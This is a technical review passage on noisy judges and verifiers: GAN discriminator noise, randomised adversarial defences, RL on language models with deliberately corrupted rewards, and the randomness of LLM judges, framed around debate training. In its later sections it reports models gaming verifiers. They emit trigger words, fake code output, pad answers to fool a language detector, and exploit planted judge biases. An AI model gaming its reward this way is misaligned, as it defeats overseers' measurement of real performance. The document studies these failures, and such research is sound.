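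Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, obtained a matching result for label smoothing, which gives the discriminator the average effect of random label flips without flipping any labels. They present smoothing as a way to speed up convergence by allowing larger steps. In their example, however, the larger steps only compensate for the weaker push, and the eigenvalues for a full update still have absolute value 1, so training does not steadily approach equilibrium.

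Zhang and colleagues trained networks to extract features that don't reveal which of several sources an example came from, against a discriminator trained to identify the source. Label smoothing raised average accuracy on a test with rotated handwritten digits from 52.1 to 62.1 per cent. They attribute much of the instability in such training to an overconfident discriminator, whose feedback can become erratic or almost vanish. Smoothing reduces that overconfidence, so it can make training more stable without damping the rotation in the training dynamics.

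### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Mescheder and colleagues also tested a penalty on the discriminator's steepness, a simplified version of one that Roth and colleagues had derived as an approximation to input noise. It adds γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator's score at real images to the discriminator's loss. In the one-parameter example, γ = 1 produces the same eigenvalues as noise with σ = 1.41, without any random draws. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with the penalty, more general networks converge if they start near equilibrium, and used it to train generators of large, detailed face images.

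The penalty became more common than the noise itself. According to *Diffusion-GAN* (2022), nobody had shown that plain input noise worked in GANs for high-dimensional images. Its method instead adds noise at many levels, from faint to strong, and the discriminator compares real and generated images at each level.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image (*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, 2025). Training diverged quickly with a penalty at real images alone, but was stable with a penalty at generated images too. The earlier proof applies only near equilibrium, and networks start far from it, where a discriminator can be flat around real images but extremely steep around generated ones.

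Training with both penalties and the usual objective was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image. It produced all of them when Huang and colleagues changed the objective so that the discriminator compared each generated image with a real one.

Random noise has since returned as a way to calculate the penalty. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), Lin, Xia and colleagues trained a generator and a discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each. The exact penalty requires differentiating a derivative, which their software for large models didn't support. They instead added faint noise to a copy of each real example and penalised the discriminator for scoring the copy differently from the original. Without this penalty, the discriminator soon separated real from generated examples almost perfectly, and the generator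 produced plain blocks of colour. They kept the discriminator's other inputs clean to avoid introducing artefacts into the output. *SeedVR2* (2025), a system for restoring damaged or low-quality video, builds on their method.

### Random mixtures of classifiers

A second line of research puts the randomness in the judge's decision. An image classifier labels pictures, and an attacker tricks it into giving the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. The standard defence trains the classifier on such attacks, but the attacker can then look for new ones.

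In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled the contest between an image classifier and an attacker as a zero-sum game. They proved that if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering images, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides play deterministically. They also proved that, for any given classifier, randomly mixing it with a second one can do better against the worst attack than using it alone. The second classifier is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first.

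One of their examples counts successful attacks on a few points. Eight attacks succeed against an ordinary classifier. Retraining it blocks five of these but creates four new ones, which leaves seven. In an even mixture of the two classifiers, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

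Randomising helps here because the attacker has to choose the altered image before the classifier is picked. It would not help if one altered image fooled both classifiers. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) states more generally that a random choice among equally good models can improve the worst case when no single input defeats all of them. Choosing at random doesn't improve average performance on a fixed set of inputs.

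Pinot and colleagues considered only deterministic attackers. This doesn't weaken their comparison, because an attacker who knows the mixture gains nothing by randomising. But a defender could adapt to any fixed attack, so an equilibrium may require both sides to randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, 2021) proved that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise.

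The theorem about mixtures holds only if the attacker incurs the penalty, the second classifier is an exact best reply, and the first has a large enough share of the mixture. It also guarantees no minimum improvement, so the gain could be tiny.

The experimental gains looked large. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the mixture of Pinot and colleagues labelled 55 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single classifier trained on attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower, at 80 per cent instead of 83. The first member of the mixture, also trained on attacks, made 80 per cent of the decisions. If it was as vulnerable as the single classifier, an attacker that ignored the second member would have held the mixture to at most

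0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 53.6 per cent

This is already below the reported 55 per cent, so the attack in the experiment was probably not the strongest available.

The second member may also have been very weak. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), this training method makes only the first classifier somewhat robust and leaves the others compromised. Suppose an attacker can fool the second member on every image. On the 42 per cent of images where the first member stays correct under attack, the mixture is right 80 per cent of the time. On the other 58 per cent, it is right at most 20 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is at most 45.2 per cent, and falls to 33.6 per cent if the changes that fool the first member also fool the second. The mixture could therefore be from about three percentage points better than the single classifier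 to eight points worse.

In general, an adversary that optimises the average over the random draw removes much of the protection that randomness appears to give. A mixture is still guaranteed to be at least as robust as its worst member. According to the 2023 paper, combining classifiers by averaging their numerical outputs lacks even this guarantee.

Some randomised classifiers don't need to be unpredictable. One common type adds random noise to an image before labelling it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to make such a classifier deterministic, with closely related robustness, by drawing enough noise samples in advance, keeping them fixed, and taking a majority vote over the resulting labels. This suggests that these classifiers benefit more from combining many noisy copies of an image than from being unpredictable to the attacker.

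### Trained judges and frozen judges

Input noise stabilises a GAN by restraining the discriminator as it learns, so it can't help in this way when the judge is frozen. In the one-parameter example, if ψ stays at 1, the generator lowers θ for ever, even past the real data at 0, because the discriminator always scores lower numbers as more real. Noise on the inputs changes the size of each update but not its direction, so the generator still moves past the data, which resembles judge hacking.

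With a frozen judge, any cycling in debate training comes from the two debaters adapting to each other, so the damping has to act on them. The GAN example suggests that damping one debater could be enough. In the two-step game, pulling only the critic towards even odds would make both players settle if their steps were small enough.

Input noise is also harder to use on text. Faint pixel noise leaves a picture's content intact, but removing the word "not" can reverse an argument. A judge could read random paraphrases of a debate instead, although a paraphrase may strengthen a bad argument or weaken a good one. A debater also usually receives only a score for the whole text, whereas an image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to adjust each pixel.

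Random mixtures carry over to debate more directly, since a designer could draw a judge at random for each debate. But over many debates, the debaters' expected reward is the average across the judges, so training optimises against that average. Drawing judges at random can reduce the reward for exploiting a bias peculiar to one judge, but an argument that exploits a bias common to all the judges works whichever one the designer draws. Debaters also have more freedom than the attackers in these experiments, who could make only tiny changes to an image.

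## Training language models on deliberately corrupted rewards

Researchers isolate the effect of noisy verdicts on learning by training a model without an opponent. The model answers questions that a program can check, such as sums or short coding problems, and this program, the verifier, replaces the judge. The researchers corrupt some of the verifier's verdicts during training, then score the trained model using uncorrupted verdicts.

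### The drift equation

Rad and colleagues derived how a model's error rate should change when the verifier makes mistakes. For a given question, the model answers wrongly with probability p. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability b (a false negative).

A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one receives an average of a. The difference, 1 − a − b, is the discriminating power J. The overall chance of acceptance is q = (1 − b) − Jp, and the rewards have standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). The update in the introduction divides rewards by σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

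Training adjusts the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A sampled wrong answer pushes z by its advantage times 1 − p, and a sampled correct answer pushes it by its advantage times −p. Weighting these pushes by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an expected change in z of −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η is the step size. A small change in z moves p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

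Every term on the right side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, errors disappear over time. If J is zero, the model only drifts at random, and if J is negative, it learns to answer incorrectly. A model that never answers a question correctly learns nothing from it, because p = 1 makes the right side zero.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". The delay can be large, though. Suppose the verifier flips 20 per cent of verdicts in each direction, so J = 0.6, and the model starts out wrong half the time. By the equation, cutting errors to 10 per cent takes 1.9 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, and cutting them to 1 per cent takes 3.8 times as many. Without noise, σ shrinks as the model approaches perfection, and dividing by it keeps the updates large. With these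 flips, σ never falls below 0.4, so dividing by it enlarges the updates much less.

### A test on coding problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers flipped each solution's test result at random. They trained the model five times at each noise setting, with 1,410 updates per run and no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

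The untrained model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 new problems on its first attempt. Training with correct verdicts raised this to 20.8 per cent, while training at J = 0.7 raised it to 18.6 per cent and training at J = 0 to only 13.4 per cent. At J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16 per cent. The direction of change therefore matched the equation, but the runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up.

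At J = 0.3, the kind of error also mattered. A model trained with a verifier that rejected 70 per cent of correct solutions but never accepted a wrong one scored 16.0 per cent. A model trained with a verifier that accepted 70 per cent of wrong solutions but never rejected a correct one scored 14.6 per cent, a difference of about eight problems.

Rad and colleagues connect this result to a formula for late training, but the formula predicts the opposite: errors eventually fall in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct answers, and only to 1/t if it sometimes does. The drift equation explains the result better when applied to early training. When a model gets a question wrong 87 per cent of the time, false positives affect most of its answers and so increase σ. At J = 0.3, learning is then about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The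 two speeds are equal when the model is right half the time, and after that learning is faster with only false positives. False positives may therefore slow learning more than false negatives do mainly on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

### How much random error models tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained several models on 374 short Python problems and tested them on 90 others. Each model wrote a group of 16 solutions to a problem, and with some probability the experimenters reversed the test results of the whole group. Qwen3 8B passed 48.7 per cent of tests before training and 89.0 per cent after clean training. Reversing 20 per cent of groups lowered its score by 0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 40 per cent lowered it by 8.4 points.

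Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. A solution without a proper code block lost a quarter of a point, and the corruption never affected this penalty. The model could therefore learn to format its code correctly even when half the groups had reversed results.

Other experiments found much larger losses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared 58 studies of verifier errors, including the work by Lv and colleagues that produced the maths results in the table.

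| Model and task | Random error | Score without noise (%) | Score with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 20% of groups reversed | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% of groups reversed | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 40% of groups reversed | 89.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of single solutions reversed | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| GLM4 9B, Python | 10% of single solutions reversed | 88.4 | 83.5 |
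| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Not given | Collapsed |

The first three rows average two late tests, and the next two use only the last test. Gupta and Joshi also report that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the noise and the training setup.

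### Why the results conflict

The damage from flipped rewards depends on whether the flips hit whole groups or single answers. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one, or 80 per cent of it at f = 0.1. Single flips do more damage, especially on hard questions. If only one of 16 answers is correct and each verdict flips with probability 0.1, the verifier rewards 1.5 wrong answers on average, and the expected advantage gap between correct and wrong answers falls to about 59 per cent of its clean value. Kenton and colleagues gave each version of a debater's turn its own verdicts, so their debate training had this more harmful kind of noise, although averaging eight votes reduced it.

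Clipping, which most training code uses, also affects the results. It stops rewarding a change in a word's probability once that probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. Plesner and colleagues used limits of 20 per cent down and 28 per cent up. Equal upward and downward pushes cancel within these limits but leave a net pull back towards the permitted range beyond them, so clipping can limit how far a run of unlucky verdicts moves the model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, and a short test that restored it raised the score under noise by about 6 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

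A reference-model penalty turns some of the delay into a permanent loss, because noise weakens the push from the rewards but not the pull of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that if the penalty's weight β stays fixed, noise always lowers the accuracy at which training settles. At that point

log-odds of a correct answer = log-odds under the reference model + J/(βσ)

Suppose the reference model is right 20 per cent of the time and the penalty weight β is 1. Accuracy settles at 68 per cent with correct verdicts and at 45 per cent when 20 per cent of verdicts in each direction are flipped. At β = 0.1, both figures round to 100 per cent. The theorem guarantees some loss, but not a large one, so the loss under a weak penalty is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

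Comparing runs after a fixed number of updates probably explains more. If noise makes learning two to four times slower, this comparison can make a delay look like a loss of final accuracy. Rad and colleagues' noisy runs all ended below the clean one, although under their theory noisy runs should eventually reach the same accuracy.

None of this explains why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 per cent of questions, since J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. The model's existing abilities seem to matter. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that noisy rewards helped only when a model was already well suited to the task. They did little for Llama-3.1-8B on maths, or for either of the tested models on hard logic problems.

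In the most extreme example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi list three possible explanations: clipping may have reinforced the model's existing behaviours, its training data may have included the test questions, or the model may have been strong enough to improve anyway. Llama models gained little or got worse. An improvement under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

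Finally, some experiments described as noisy used fixed errors, which more training cannot average out. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores across five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were meant to be wrong. About 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted answer keys in a similar way, using the most common wrong answer among 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost the whole key was wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions.

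### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows a and b, subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J makes the average corrected reward equal the true one. The correction must come after the update has normalised the rewards, because normalising would cancel any earlier correction. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the two rates for existing reward models from labelled examples. Their correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding.

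Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation, so the method becomes less useful as J approaches zero. Cai and colleagues propose another correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction failed on answer keys containing the model's own errors, even with the true error rates. Neither method accounts for an error rate that depends on what the model writes, and nobody has tested either against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

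### When the error depends on the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors in the reward with systematic ones on the same task. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with a perfect verifier. The table gives the models' accuracy on new sums after 500 updates.

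| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

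Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still far behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Both kinds of random error in the table have J = 0.5, but OLMo did worse with false negatives and Qwen did slightly worse with false positives. It is therefore too early to say that false positives always do more harm.

Systematic false negatives also caused little more than a delay, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo instead added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

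Systematic false positives did lasting damage by making training plateau. When the verifier accepted near misses, both models learned to get close to the right answer. After about 50 updates, the verifier was accepting almost everything, so every answer in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped. Accepting any answer that opened with "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models learned to open with the word and then usually did the sum correctly, but the reward no longer favored better answers.

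The word "python" caused a collapse because it led the models to write code that they could not run and then make up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this effect with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are better than average and negative if they are worse.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1 per cent of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. Accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the model ended up repeating the prompt, with an accuracy of 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar negative conditional advantage but was rarer, at 5.9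 per cent, and the model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy. A harmful trigger is therefore most dangerous when the model already uses it often.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

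The drift equation also fails to predict the collapse. The "python" verifier accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 minus its false-positive rate and could never fall below zero. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here some wrong answers were certain to pass. In a more detailed version of Rad and colleagues' model, the most common kinds of rewarded answer grow fastest. A single habit that earns a reward on every question can easily become the most common kind, and so could crowd out correct reasoning.

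With a perfect verifier on every tenth update, the models improved after a delay instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second update, and even then the models generally kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### A trigger that pays only part of the time

In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the systematic errors inconsistent, so that a wrong answer containing "python" passed only some of the time. Correct answers still always passed. When such wrong answers passed 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 updates. When such answers passed only half the time, neither model exploited the error, and both learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

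How often each approach earns a reward may explain this. Answers in the "python" style are nearly always wrong, so they earn a reward about as often as the trigger works, while honest reasoning earns one as often as it gives the right answer. A trigger that works half the time therefore earns rewards more often only while the model gets fewer than half its sums right. Both models could learn to get about 90 per cent right, so honest reasoning eventually earned rewards more often than even a trigger that worked 80 per cent of the time.

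The same trigger could be worth exploiting on harder questions. If a model could never exceed 30 per cent accuracy by honest means, a trick that worked half the time would still earn more reward. Debate training is meant for hard questions, so this experiment may understate the risk of intermittent errors in debate.

The experiment also gives little support for making a judge random. The experimenters could weaken the trigger without affecting correct answers because they knew which acceptances were mistakes. A designer who knew that could correct the mistakes directly. If the designer instead cancels half of all acceptances at random, the trigger is rewarded half the time, but so is a correct answer, and using the trigger remains as attractive as before relative to answering correctly. The only change is that J halves, which slows learning.

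Adding a second judge that accepts correct answers but doesn't reward the trigger would reproduce the experiment. If each judge decides half the cases, chosen at random, the trigger is rewarded half the time and a correct answer is always rewarded. Averaging both judges' verdicts on every answer would give the same expected rewards with less noise, so choosing between the judges at random adds nothing.

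Randomising a rule can still help when it changes the average reward in a useful way. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a 2026 paper on competitive programming, a correct solution originally received no reward if it exceeded a fixed length. The researchers then drew the limit at random for each solution. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a correct solution of 9,000 tokens is rewarded three quarters of the time and one of 11,000 a quarter of the time. This gives the model a reason to shorten long solutions gradually, and accuracy rose faster with length. Fixed rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 for those two solutions would create the same average incentive without random draws.

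### Errors in working verifiers

Real verifiers often make systematic mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used configurations of programs that check maths answers. One allows an error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Others rejected correct answers because they ended with a full stop.

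Language-model judges can make errors that are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94 per cent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues also replaced their coding tests with language-model judges at temperature zero. With a small judge, Qwen3 8B's true score peaked at 70.4 per cent after 39 steps and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 87.1 per cent. Plesner and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

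Other systematic errors turn out to be almost harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks with either of two sets of tests. The original set has about three tests per task and lets some wrong programs through. The stricter set has about 105 per task. Zhang did five training runs of 400 updates with each set, then scored the models on new tasks using the stricter kind of test.

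The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.4 points higher to 0.7 lower. About half of the suspect programs that earned rewards were wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

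The difference from "python" is probably in how many tasks reward the same error. A wrong program that passes one task's tests gets no reward on the next task, so the model has no general habit to learn. Zhang found 55 examples in the largest category of wrong programs, and no two were the same. A longer run or a more capable model might still find a trick that works across many tasks.

### One learner and two

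In all these experiments, the verifier judges the model's answer alone, so the best answer to a question stays the same throughout training. In debate, the best argument depends on what the opponent has learned to attack, so a positive J no longer guarantees that training settles. In the two-step game, flipped verdicts with a positive J only slow the players' circling. These experiments train a single model without an opponent, so they can't show circling or measure exploitability.

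J can also change, because the critic affects how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to vary over time, but their experiments kept it fixed. They left the case in which the model and its source of reward change together for future work.

The critic's reward could even lower J. Suppose the proposer is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so J = 0.5. If the critic learns to expose every wrong answer, J rises to 0.8, but the critic's winning rate rises only from 30 to 36 per cent. If it instead learns misleading attacks that cut the acceptance of correct answers from 80 to 50 per cent, J falls to 0.2 and its winning rate rises to 54 per cent. Both strategies cut an acceptance rate by 30 points, but the misleading attacks add four times as much to the critic's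 winning rate because it faces four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. If these attacks pushed J below zero, the proposer would start learning to give wrong answers. Exposing real errors would then add more to the critic's winning rate, and J could rise again.

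## How random language-model judges are, and what averaging recovers

The corruption experiments fixed the verifier's error rates in advance, but a language-model judge's error rates depend partly on how the designer turns its output into a verdict.

### Four ways to read a verdict

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Suppose a judge has to answer "correct" or "wrong" and gives "correct" a probability of 0.8. The designer can use:

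- the most likely verdict, which here is always "correct"
- one sampled verdict, which is "correct" 80 per cent of the time
- the mean of several sampled verdicts, such as 0.75 when six out of eight are "correct"
- the probability itself, 0.8, which takes only one run but requires access to the model's word probabilities

The choice between using a judge's most likely verdict and sampling one can matter a lot, as two hypothetical judges show. A lenient judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.6. Its most likely verdict is always to accept, so J = 0, while a single sampled verdict gives J = 0.2. A balanced judge accepts correct answers with probability 0.6 and wrong ones with probability 0.4. Its most likely verdict is to accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, so J = 1, but a single sampled verdict again gives only 0.2.

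Both judges' probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, because correct answers always score 0.2 higher. The update in the introduction divides rewards by their spread within a group, so a small gap is enough if it is reliable. In a large group where half the answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives correct answers an average advantage 2 higher than that of wrong ones. The lenient judge's probabilities also give a gap of 2, while its eight-vote means give 1.07 and its single votes give 0.44.

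Turning several votes into a majority verdict can lose this information. With the lenient judge, a majority of five raises J to 0.26, but a majority of 101 lowers it to 0.02, because with more votes the majority more often matches the judge's most likely verdict. Many real judges also lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier for maths answers with 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives, but also a reward model that errs mostly by rejecting.

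These calculations assume that a judge is equally likely to accept any correct answer. Another judge might always accept a particular 80 per cent of correct answers and a particular 60 per cent of wrong ones, and always reject the rest. All four methods would then give J = 0.2, and more votes wouldn't help. A designer has to have the judge decide the same debates several times to find out how much of its error is noise.

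### The mean against the most likely verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely verdict with the mean of the judge's probability distribution. They asked GPT-4o and three smaller models which of two answers people preferred, using 2,985 pairs from one benchmark and 1,132 from another. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and type of question.

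Most of the gain came from breaking ties. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without explaining itself, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35 per cent of the pairs in the larger benchmark. The mean score was higher for the preferred answer in 69 per cent of those pairs. Since a tie counted as half right, breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points by which the mean improved accuracy, from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Ties also matter in training, because equal rewards provide no signal for favouring one answer over another.

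Asking the judge for an explanation before it scored narrowed the distribution of its scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on the larger benchmark. Explaining first also lowered the accuracy of Llama's mean score from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent. But explanations generally helped the smaller models when they chose directly between two answers, so the results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse overall.

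A narrow distribution after an explanation can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues had the judge write only its most likely explanation and then read the probabilities that followed, but a different explanation might have led to the opposite verdict. If 60 per cent of a judge's possible explanations end in near-certain acceptance and the rest in near-certain rejection, the probability of acceptance after any one of them is close to 0 or 1. That probability is no more informative than a single sampled verdict, and estimating the 60 per cent requires several complete runs.

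*Rating Roulette* (2025) also found a benefit from repeated runs. A majority of three runs agreed with human judgements more often than a single run did, and switching off sampling lowered accuracy for both models tested. Neither result shows how much a trained debater would gain, because a read-out that ranks fixed answers well may still reward a trick that those answers don't contain.

### More votes or more debates

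Kenton and colleagues average eight votes per debate. For the lenient judge, the formula in the introduction gives this average a standard deviation of 0.14 on correct answers and 0.17 on wrong ones. These are not much less than 0.2, the difference between the expected averages for correct and wrong answers.

Even so, eight votes make comparisons much more useful, mainly by turning ties into correct rankings. If the lenient judge votes once on a correct answer and once on a wrong one, the correct answer comes out ahead 32 per cent of the time and behind 12 per cent, and the two tie 56 per cent of the time. With eight votes on each, the correct answer is ahead 73 per cent of the time and still behind 12 per cent.

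The same budget could instead pay for more debates. Suppose a designer wants to estimate how often a style of argument wins, using D debates with n votes each. The variance of the estimate is

(V_debate + V_vote / n) / D

where V_debate is the variance in the chance of winning from one debate to the next, and V_vote is the average variance of a single vote within a debate. If producing a debate costs as much as c votes, the best number of votes per debate is

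n = √(c × V_vote / V_debate)

with a minimum of one. The table assumes a V_debate of 0.05, a V_vote of 0.2 and a budget equal to the cost of 2,800 votes.

| Cost of producing a debate, in votes | Best votes per debate | Standard error with one vote (points) | Standard error with eight votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 9 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

When debates take little compute, running a new debate is more useful than adding another vote on an old one, because it averages out variation in both the debates and the judge's votes. Eight votes per debate make sense when the debaters take far more compute to run than the judge.

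Research on fine-tuning has found a similar dependence on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. Across five classification tasks, it was best to buy only weak labels on budgets up to $64, only good labels above $1,024, and a mixture in between. The comparison is loose because weak labels can contain systematic errors, whereas extra votes only reduce noise in the reward.

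### What temperature changes

For a judge that gives a one-word verdict, sampling temperature moves the verdict between the most likely word and a coin toss. If the judge accepts an answer with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it accepts it with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The discriminating power of one sampled verdict changes as follows:

| Temperature | Lenient judge (J) | Balanced judge (J) |
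|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Lowering the temperature always makes verdicts more repeatable. It also makes them more informative, down to a temperature of zero, if the judge's tipping point lies between right and wrong answers. The lenient judge's J peaks near a temperature of 0.5 and falls to zero as the temperature drops further. Some randomness is therefore better than none for this judge, though using its word probabilities directly would be better still.

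*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much temperature affects the spread of a judge's scores. The judge rated 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a scale from −10 to 10. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the mean score and the intended level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures.

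The ranking was easy, however, because ten responses were strongly sycophantic, ten were neutral and ten were strongly the opposite. In the larger set from which Bohacek and colleagues drew them, these levels averaged 9.5, 6.0 and −9.2. The correlation also used means of five scores, which removed much of the noise. If two responses differed by only half a point, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.01 would put single scores in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time, and means of five about 22 per cent.

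Temperature made little difference in other tests either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran Llama and Gemini judges at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and found that their agreement with people hardly changed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a small Qwen3 judge's verdicts on pairs of answers were. On hard questions, this measure stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Both tests pooled many items, so random errors on individual items could largely cancel. The results suggest that temperature has little effect on a judge's overall accuracy, but a debater is rewarded for each debate separately, so random errors could still affect individual rewards.

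### What more votes leave in place

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three terms:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Averaging more votes reduces a judge's noise but not its bias, which judge hacking increases. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with eight biases planted in judges, in which the trained models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

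Removing noise can speed up judge hacking, because averaging strengthens the judge's preferences whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the judge accepts a misleading argument with probability 0.9 and an honest one with probability 0.8. With one vote on each, the misleading argument scores higher 18 per cent of the time and lower 8 per cent of the time. With the exact probabilities, it always scores higher.

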